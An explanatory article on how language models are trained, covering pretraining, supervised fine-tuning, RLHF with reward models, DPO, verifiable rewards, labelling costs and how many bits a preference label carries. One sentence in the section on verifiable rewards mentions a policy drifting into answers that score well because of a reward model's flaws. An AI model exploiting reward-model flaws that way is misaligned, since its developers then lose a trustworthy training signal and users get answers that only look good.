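# Pretraining and preference optimisation: why preferences refine a model that is already capable

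## The stages of training and what each one optimises

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. Many developers now add a mid-training stage, which keeps the pretraining objective but uses a smaller, selected body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and goes on to preference optimisation, which trains the model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better.

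Preference training nearly always comes late in this order, and the usual explanation is that it refines a model that already has the relevant knowledge and skill. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that training InstructGPT, its early assistant model, "unlocks" capabilities that the base model, GPT-3, already had. Researchers now dispute how far this holds. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what each stage optimises. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" is enough to show the differences.

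### Pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, start out random. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn.

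Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. For next-token prediction it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely one adds a lot. A model with random parameters spreads its probability roughly evenly, so with GPT-2's vocabulary it starts at about 10.8 per token (the natural logarithm of 50,257). The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the change in the loss if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step downhill and repeats this with the next batch of text, over trillions of tokens in current models.

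A model has to learn grammar, facts and reasoning to predict such varied text well, even though the formula mentions none of them. After "The rocks that the astronaut brought back", the next word is far more likely to be "were" than "was", and predicting this requires matching the verb to the plural "rocks" rather than the nearer singular "astronaut". Continuing "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July" requires knowing the year. Continuing "417 × 68 =" requires a product that probably never appeared in the training text. No network has room to store every multiplication, so a procedure that computes the answer, or at least approximates it, is a more efficient way to reach a low loss. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities as what pretraining builds.

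The same objective also trains the model to reproduce whatever else is in the text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know about it, but a perfect predictor of human text would also assert it about half the time, and the loss would reward it for doing so.

The moon-landing prompt shows the gap. A line like that on a web page is often one item in a list of similar lines, so a likely continuation is another item. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 almost exactly this prompt, it produced a series of further requests, beginning "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web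 page. The failure is little evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about the Apollo programme. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the same thing with a later and larger base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and assorted scraps of website text. Base models have become more flexible since GPT-3, which Lambert attributes to mid-training and better mixtures of data. A recent one may well answer the moon-landing prompt directly, although the pretraining loss has no term for doing so.

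### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the loss and changes the text. People, or another model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y^\star$ is the chosen answer. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, so training does not push the model towards producing prompts. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

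After this stage, a model would tend to answer the moon-landing prompt with something like this invented example: "In July 1969 the Apollo 11 spacecraft carried three astronauts to the Moon. Two of them descended in the lunar module and collected samples." The answer is true and responds to the request, but most six-year-olds would stop following it by the second sentence.

The loss has trouble correcting that. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that next-token training does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from an unimportant one, such as picking a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. Ouyang and colleagues saw a symptom of this in their SFT models. The models began to overfit after a single pass through the data, with the loss on held-out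 examples getting worse, yet further passes (they made 16) kept improving the ratings that people gave the answers.

### Preference optimisation

The remedy is to train on judgements of whole answers. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by sampling several answers to each prompt from the SFT model. Labellers then compare the answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

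Suppose the SFT model produces the Apollo 11 answer above and also this one: "A long time ago, some brave people flew to the Moon in a big rocket. They walked around, picked up some rocks and came home." A labeller would probably prefer the second. That choice becomes one pair in the data, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one.

Labellers cannot judge every answer that training will generate, so the next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is normally a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

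$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$; $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a two-point lead 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all the pairs. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding five points to every answer to the moon-landing prompt would not change them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

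Reinforcement learning then raises the score. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, and the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures that movement as the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's answers, and $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the log ratio is 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.14 points off that answer's score. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the reward model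 was trained on.

In each round the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty. An ordinary gradient cannot pass from the score back into the policy, because generating text means choosing discrete tokens. Policy-gradient methods get round this by working with the probability of the sampled answer:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

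The gradient on the right is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than the policy's average, so the update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, also limits how far the probabilities can shift in one update. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into this stage to protect abilities that preference training was eroding.

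InstructGPT's answer to the moon-landing prompt, as reported by Axios, opens "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" and adds that they sent the pictures back so that everyone could see them. This is one sample, and OpenAI chose it for display. It has features that a labeller would reward in an answer for a small child: it is short, omits dates and names of spacecraft, and describes one thing to picture. A different group of labellers might have rewarded different features. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

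The method is older than its use on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model two years later. They could steer the style of a passage with 5,000 comparisons, but when they used 60,000 to train summarisation, the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences, possibly because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries by using larger models and supervising the labellers more closely. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained with SFT alone. Ouyang and colleagues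 extended the method from summaries to general instructions, and labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO became the standard procedure for the next few years.

### Direct preference optimisation

With PPO, that procedure uses four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function that estimates expected reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can badly distort the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the same preference pairs with a single loss.

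The trick is algebraic. For any reward function the RLHF objective has an exact best policy $\pi^*$, and rearranging the formula for that policy expresses the reward in terms of it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains serves as a score for each answer, computed from the policy in training and the reference model:

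$$s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both scores are zero, and the formula puts the chance of the labeller's choice at 50% for every pair. Say that training then doubles the probability of the plainer moon-landing answer and halves that of the Apollo 11 one. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the predicted chance rises only to 53%, so the loss goes on pushing. It pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

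DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training, but it keeps the preference pairs, the reference model and $\beta$. Its drawback is that the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, which may stop resembling its own as it changes. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO. Lambert, who has built several open models with DPO, is less enthusiastic. He estimates that it gives 80% or more of the final performance for far less cost and trouble, and thinks that reinforcement learning generally performs better, though the evidence is mixed.

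### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a different thing from preference optimisation, although people often call both "RL". Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for post-training, coined the name. In RLVR a program decides the reward, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code:

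$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program finds } y \text{ correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes RLVR from RLHF by its use of a verification function in place of the reward model. Both methods update the policy in the same way. The policy generates answers, each answer receives a reward, and PPO or a related algorithm makes the better answers more likely. Lambert describes researchers adapting RLHF code for RLVR, often with the KL penalty turned off. Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't establish whether it learned from preferences, because RLVR doesn't use them. DPO does use preferences, but it has no reinforcement learning loop.

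A program that computes the reward gives an answer the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a reward model is an approximation, and the policy can drift into answers that score well because of the reward model's flaws. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, making the task verifiable if at all possible. Open-ended helpfulness is usually hard to verify with a program. For the moon-landing prompt, a program could check that an explanation has fewer than 50 words, or that any year in it is 1969, but many useless explanations would pass both checks, and the program could not tell whether a six-year-old would understand them.

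Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and published scores after each stage. The scores show that the same stage can raise performance on one benchmark and lower it on another. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, the largest version won 30.4% of comparisons after SFT, 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after RLVR. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.4% after SFT, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. These results come from one training sequence, and the RLVR data included problems of the MATH type, so the last gain was on problems similar to those in the training data.

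## How much data and compute each stage uses, and why preference labels are scarce

InstructGPT is an old example but a useful one, because Ouyang and colleagues reported both the size of each post-training stage and the compute used for pretraining. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, each with a demonstration. The reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning used a separate set of 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

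There were more preference pairs than prompts because each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, so 33,000 rankings give between 198,000 and 1.2 million. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of prompts is therefore a better measure of how much the labellers contributed.

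Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. SFT on the largest model took 4.9, or 0.13% of the pretraining figure, and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or 1.6%. The 60 includes the next-token training that Ouyang and colleagues mixed in, so training on preferences took less than 1.6%. These figures exclude the contractors' time.

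Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which is strong evidence that it was more useful but only weak evidence that it was more capable. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% asked for classification or question answering. When a prompt asks for a story, labellers will prefer a model that writes one to a model that continues with more requests, regardless of what else the two models can do.

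GPT-3 also did better when Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples before the prompt. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with the examples only 71% of the time. The examples didn't change GPT-3's parameters, so part of the gap must have come from GPT-3 not using abilities it already had. The small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues concluded only that, for their customers' mix of tasks, spending money on this kind of training was more effective than spending it on a larger model.

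### A recent pipeline

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every training stage and a diary of how long each one took. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, with the largest InstructGPT model.

| Stage | InstructGPT: data | InstructGPT: compute (petaflop/s-days) | Olmo 3 Think: data | Olmo 3 Think: time |
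|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | GPT-3, already trained | 3,640 | 5.5 trillion tokens | 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | None | None | 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion with more long documents | 2.5 days |
| SFT | 13,000 prompts with demonstrations | 4.9 | 2.25 million examples | 2 days |
| Preference data | 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | Reward model, not itemised | 200,000 pairs for DPO | 18 hours for one set of runs, spread over several days |
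| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts | 60 | 105,000 prompts | 5 days |

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took nine of those days, or 16%, but much of that time went on evaluation, cluster failures and repeat runs with different settings. A fairer measure is GPU-days, the number of GPUs multiplied by the days they ran. Pretraining used about 40,700 GPU-days, while one SFT run used 384 (0.9% as much) and one DPO run used at most 48 (0.1%). Reinforcement learning uses much more compute than SFT or DPO, and after the first release the team continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

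From InstructGPT to Olmo 3, SFT data grew about 170-fold, while the number of prompts with preference data grew sixfold. The number of preference pairs may not have grown at all. Contractors wrote many of InstructGPT's demonstrations and ranked its answers, whereas other language models wrote most of Olmo 3's SFT examples and all the answers in its preference pairs. Human labour therefore explains the small numbers for InstructGPT much better than those for Olmo 3.

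### What makes a human label expensive

Pretraining text supplies its own labels. Whoever wrote "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July 1969" also supplied the correct answer to every next-token prediction in the sentence. A preference label requires someone to read at least two answers and compare them. If that takes five minutes, 200,000 pairs need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work for one person. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank several answers at once, partly to speed this up, and had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons". They also had to recruit and train the labellers, write detailed instructions and answer questions in a shared chat room.

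Almost anyone can say which account of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, but choosing between two proofs or two medical explanations takes knowledge that most labellers lack. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip comparisons that needed expertise they did not have. This protects the quality of the data but leaves the hardest prompts with the fewest labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much more careful labelling improves a reward model. Starting from a model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, they had the same annotators label three similar batches of pairs. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the new labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1. The full procedure, which took the most work, produced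 a gain of 3.2. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine, had a language model run any code, and could consult other models, but made the final decision themselves. The three batches differed by up to 0.6 points before this experiment, so the 0.4 gain could be noise, but the 3.2 gain is too large to be explained that way.

Labellers also disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, two labellers made the same choice 72.6% of the time, when coin-tossing would give 50%. To see what this means for a single label, suppose that every pair has an answer that most people would choose, and that each labeller independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability

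$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.726 gives $p \approx 0.84$, so about one label in six would go against the majority. Taking the majority vote of three labellers would cut that to about one in fourteen, at three times the price. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide.

Better recruitment might not make labellers agree more often. Those who supplied the training data had passed a screening test, but a separate group that had not taken it agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. In earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers comparing summaries agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what people want, and a majority vote then hides those differences rather than correcting an error. For example, Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, it may be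 right to give more weight to labellers from that group.

Finally, a preference label becomes less useful as training changes the answers a model gives, whereas a web page is as useful for pretraining the next model as it was for the last. Each label compares two particular answers. The preference for the rocket story over the Apollo 11 account is useful while the policy still produces both. Once nearly all its answers are short and simple, the old label does little to show which of them is best. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, although most of their own data came from the SFT models.

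Preference pairs can still help when their answers come from other sources than the model being trained. None of the answers in Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs came from Olmo 3, yet training on them improved most of its benchmark scores. The loss of relevance probably matters more when a reward model has to score the policy's current outputs.

### When a language model does the labelling

A language model can compare two answers in seconds, and can do it again whenever the policy changes. Using these comparisons as preference labels, which is known as AI feedback, removes most of the cost of a label. It also lets researchers test whether preference training would benefit from much more data.

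Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by language models, and trained reward models on them. In an early experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small, carefully chosen set they had started with. When they added curated pairs instead, scores kept rising. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

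In their curation, people first checked a small set of pairs under the strict procedure described above. A group of language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. Pairs of the kinds that the current reward model got wrong were more likely to be selected. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The reward model then checked the tens of millions that remained. A pair could stay if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and the language models settled any disagreements. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

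The human part was small but hard to replace. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples to follow added 0.9 points over their unaided labels. Many of the public labels also turned out to be the wrong way round. When Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs their process had discarded, training on the swapped pairs helped. Trustworthy labels are therefore still scarce, even though cheap ones are abundant.

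More data helped on some tasks more than others. Adding the swapped pairs to the 26 million raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2% on a benchmark of factual and technical correctness, and from 77.3% to 79.8% on a companion benchmark of ordinary human preferences. One of the larger gains, from 86.5% to 93.5%, came on the hardest part of a benchmark that tests whether a reward model judges an answer by its substance rather than its style. Accuracy at judging code rose by about as much, from 78.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy at judging whether an answer had followed precise instructions rose by less than two points. In mathematics, accuracy did not change on one benchmark and rose by more than five points on another.

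*WorldPM* (2025) found a sharper split between the kinds of judgement that improve with scale and those that don't. Its reward models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and learned from about 15 million preference pairs from public forums. Their ability to spot deceptive features in an answer improved steadily with more data and larger models. Only the larger models improved on knowledge questions with a definite answer. Results on subjective preferences, meaning the tastes of a limited group of people or AI judges, showed no scaling trend.

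One plausible reason is that a fact is the same for every labeller, so a model can still learn it from millions of noisy labels by strangers. Taste differs between groups, and more labels from forum users may do little to help a model predict the preferences of the people behind a particular benchmark. Liu and colleagues did see some improvement on human preferences, but their extra data was heavily curated. The forum data was still useful as a starting point, since further training on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples worked better from a *WorldPM* model, with gains of more than 5% on many of the main subtasks.

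Both projects mainly measured how well a reward model picks the better answer, which does not show that a policy trained with it gives better answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that a higher score on one popular reward-model benchmark often did not carry over to others.

### Pairs made from a strong and a weak model

Ettinger and colleagues labelled much of their preference data without a judge. For each prompt, they took one answer from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. They labelled the strong model's answer as preferred without checking either. Some of these labels must be wrong, since the small model sometimes gives the better answer, but the difference in ability makes them right on average.

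By the end of SFT, further training on Qwen3 32B's answers made Olmo 3 Think worse, so its developers turned to preference pairs. Pairing the same answers with a weaker model's and training with DPO made it better. SFT raises the probability of everything in the strong answer, including its quirks and mistakes. DPO raises the strong answer's probability relative to the weak one's, so features that both answers share largely cancel out, leaving what the strong model does differently. On this account, the size of the gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

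The team's results with AI feedback support the same conclusion. They reused the method that produced the preference data for Olmo 2, the previous generation, but with a better judge and better models writing the answers. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model averaged 55.4 with the new data and 55.5 with the old. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the answers had become so uniformly good that comparing them taught the model little. The average rose to 57.4 when they included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. It was 57.6 with the unjudged strong-and-weak pairs, and 60.4 with a combination of the two kinds of data.

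The model trained on strong-and-weak pairs did better at mathematics, scoring 79.1% on the MATH benchmark against 72.6% for the one trained on judged pairs. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, it scored 78.6%, below both the model trained on judged pairs (82.3%) and the model before any preference training (83.2%). Both kinds of pair were biased towards longer answers, because larger models tend to write them and AI judges tend to favour them, so a model can learn that longer is better. For the Instruct model's chat data, the team dropped pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

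Generating such pairs takes only computing time, so Ettinger and colleagues could have used many more. They found that the best number depends on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until training had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs left them unchanged or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving when the other two began to fall. The team ended up tuning the amount of preference data, as they would the learning rate.

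This is far from the millions of pairs that helped Liu and colleagues, but they were training a reward model, and extra pairs only change how well a reward model judges responses. Under DPO, each extra pair moves the policy itself further from its starting point, and Olmo 3's scores suggest that moving further stops helping sooner on some tasks than on others.

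## How much a preference label can teach

The number of labels is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from them, because some labels are more informative than others. Information theory measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. More generally, when an event with probability $p$ happens, it provides

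$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. An event with a probability of one in a thousand provides about 10 bits, and an event that was certain provides none. The pretraining loss is the same quantity with natural logarithms, so GPT-2's starting loss of 10.8 per token equals 15.6 bits.

### Counting the bits in a comparison

A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes. If the first answer wins with probability $p$, the comparison provides on average

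$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This average is the entropy of the outcome, and it reaches its maximum of one bit when $p$ is 1/2. If a reward model already gives the rocket story an 88% chance of beating the Apollo 11 account, a labeller's choice between them adds only 0.53 bits on average.

There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers, so a ranking provides at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, or 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine cannot provide 36 bits in total, because a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

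InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. If all 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers, they would have contained at most 610,000 bits, or about 76 kilobytes. If all had covered four, the maximum would have been 151,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. The true maximum lies between the two, and a single phone photo is many times larger than either.

A language model can store far more than this. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be memorised, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) had estimated 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. On these estimates, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could store between 350 and 630 billion bits. The most information that InstructGPT's labellers could have given it is less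 than two millionths of that capacity.

Noise lowers the ceiling further. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers implied that each was right about 84% of the time. A label that is right with probability $q$ provides

$$1 - H(q)$$

bits about which answer is better, and for $q = 0.84$ this is about 0.36. If noise shrinks a whole ranking in the same proportion, the 76 kilobytes become 27.

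The 0.36 figure relies on the assumptions behind the 84%, and on both answers being equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The least realistic assumption is that every pair is equally hard. Suppose labellers always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which also produces 73% agreement. A learner that could tell the clear pairs from the others would get one bit from each clear pair and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.46 bits per label. If it could not tell them apart, each label would be right only 73% of the time and would provide 0.16 bits. The same agreement rate can therefore correspond to labels that differ almost threefold in how much they teach.

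### When a close vote hides a large difference

Labellers may also split evenly because they did not notice the difference between the answers. For example, two long accounts of the moon landing might match except that one puts Michael Collins on the surface, when in fact he stayed in orbit. A labeller who checks will strongly prefer the accurate account, but one in a hurry may miss the error and choose at random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split implies that the two answers are about equally good.

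Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds the labeller's attention to the model. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(a\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much better that answer is on full reflection and $a$ is the labeller's attention to the difference. This probability depends only on the product $a\Delta$, so a large difference under little attention looks the same as a small difference under full attention. When attention is low, the information in each label is roughly proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

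Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two answers is better. If the difference has size $\delta$ and the chance of deciding wrongly may not exceed $\alpha$, the number of labels must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{a\delta \tanh(a\delta/2)}$$

For a difference of one point and an error rate of 5%, this requires at least 4 labels at full attention ($a = 1$), 14 at half attention and 325 at a tenth.

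More labels do not always solve the problem. Suppose that answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. They choose B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw that separates C from B is obvious. The majority is right about every pair. Yet a reward model that gives each answer a single score will put B above A, however many such labels it is trained on, because B's large win over C raises B's score.

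There is still little evidence that this matters in practice. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. No single set of scores could fully explain the votes, but the misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison and was not statistically significant under some ways of counting ties. The votes also combined many people and prompts, so the misfit may have a cause other than varying attention.

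The other test used a laboratory task with a known right answer. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single judgement provided 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, similar to the 0.36 estimated above, though the two tasks are too different for this to confirm the estimate. It provided only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, whereas the response time provided 0.035 bits, because people took longer over close calls. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release response times along with labels, which would help separate near-ties from differences that labellers missed.

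### Being told the answer and being told "wrong"

A reward in RLVR provides at most one bit, like a comparison, because the program reports only success or failure. Supervised learning has no such limit. For example, suppose a model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token in the text "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July". Pretraining reveals the token, which provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model guesses a token and the reward shows only whether the guess was right, which provides $H(p)$ bits on average.

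| Probability of the correct token | Bits from seeing it | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The difference is enormous for a model that knows nothing. Such a model has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the right token from a large vocabulary, and learning that a guess was wrong rules out only that token. A reward therefore becomes informative only once the model succeeds fairly often, and getting it to that point is a separate problem.

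The bottom row compares a single outcome of supervised learning with an average for the reward, so it only appears to show that a reward teaches more than the correct answer once the model is usually right. The model gains 0.15 bits when the token it predicted is correct. In the other 10% of cases, the correct token is one to which it gave a low probability, and seeing it provides at least 3.3 bits. Averaged over both cases, supervised learning provides at least 0.47 bits.

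The same holds at every level of ability. Anyone who knows the correct token can work out whether a guess was right, so the pass-or-fail result can never contain more information than the token does. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens accurate probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the correct token provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing in proportion to the probabilities and being told "right" or "wrong" provides 0.91 bits. The two signals are equal only when there are two possibilities, because "wrong" then identifies the other one.

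When two answers are both poor, a program that gives a pass-or-fail reward would fail both, but a labeller can still say which is less bad. The preference label may then carry close to a full bit of information, even though the model has never produced a good answer. However, the label doesn't show what a good answer would look like.

### Bits per token of training

Rewards look even worse when the comparison includes the computation used. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information each token of training can provide. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 given how common each token is. Context makes the next token more predictable, so he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

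In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single bit of information, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, such as writing and testing software, Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess, which puts the figure below one millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the shift from pretraining to this kind of training reduces the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

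Preference labels on ordinary answers provide more bits per token than this because the answers are shorter. The two moon-landing answers total about 60 tokens, so a 0.36-bit label provides about 0.006 bits per token. With two answers of 500 tokens each, it provides about 0.0004 bits per token. Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, still provides roughly 500 times as much per token in the first case and 8,000 times as much in the second.

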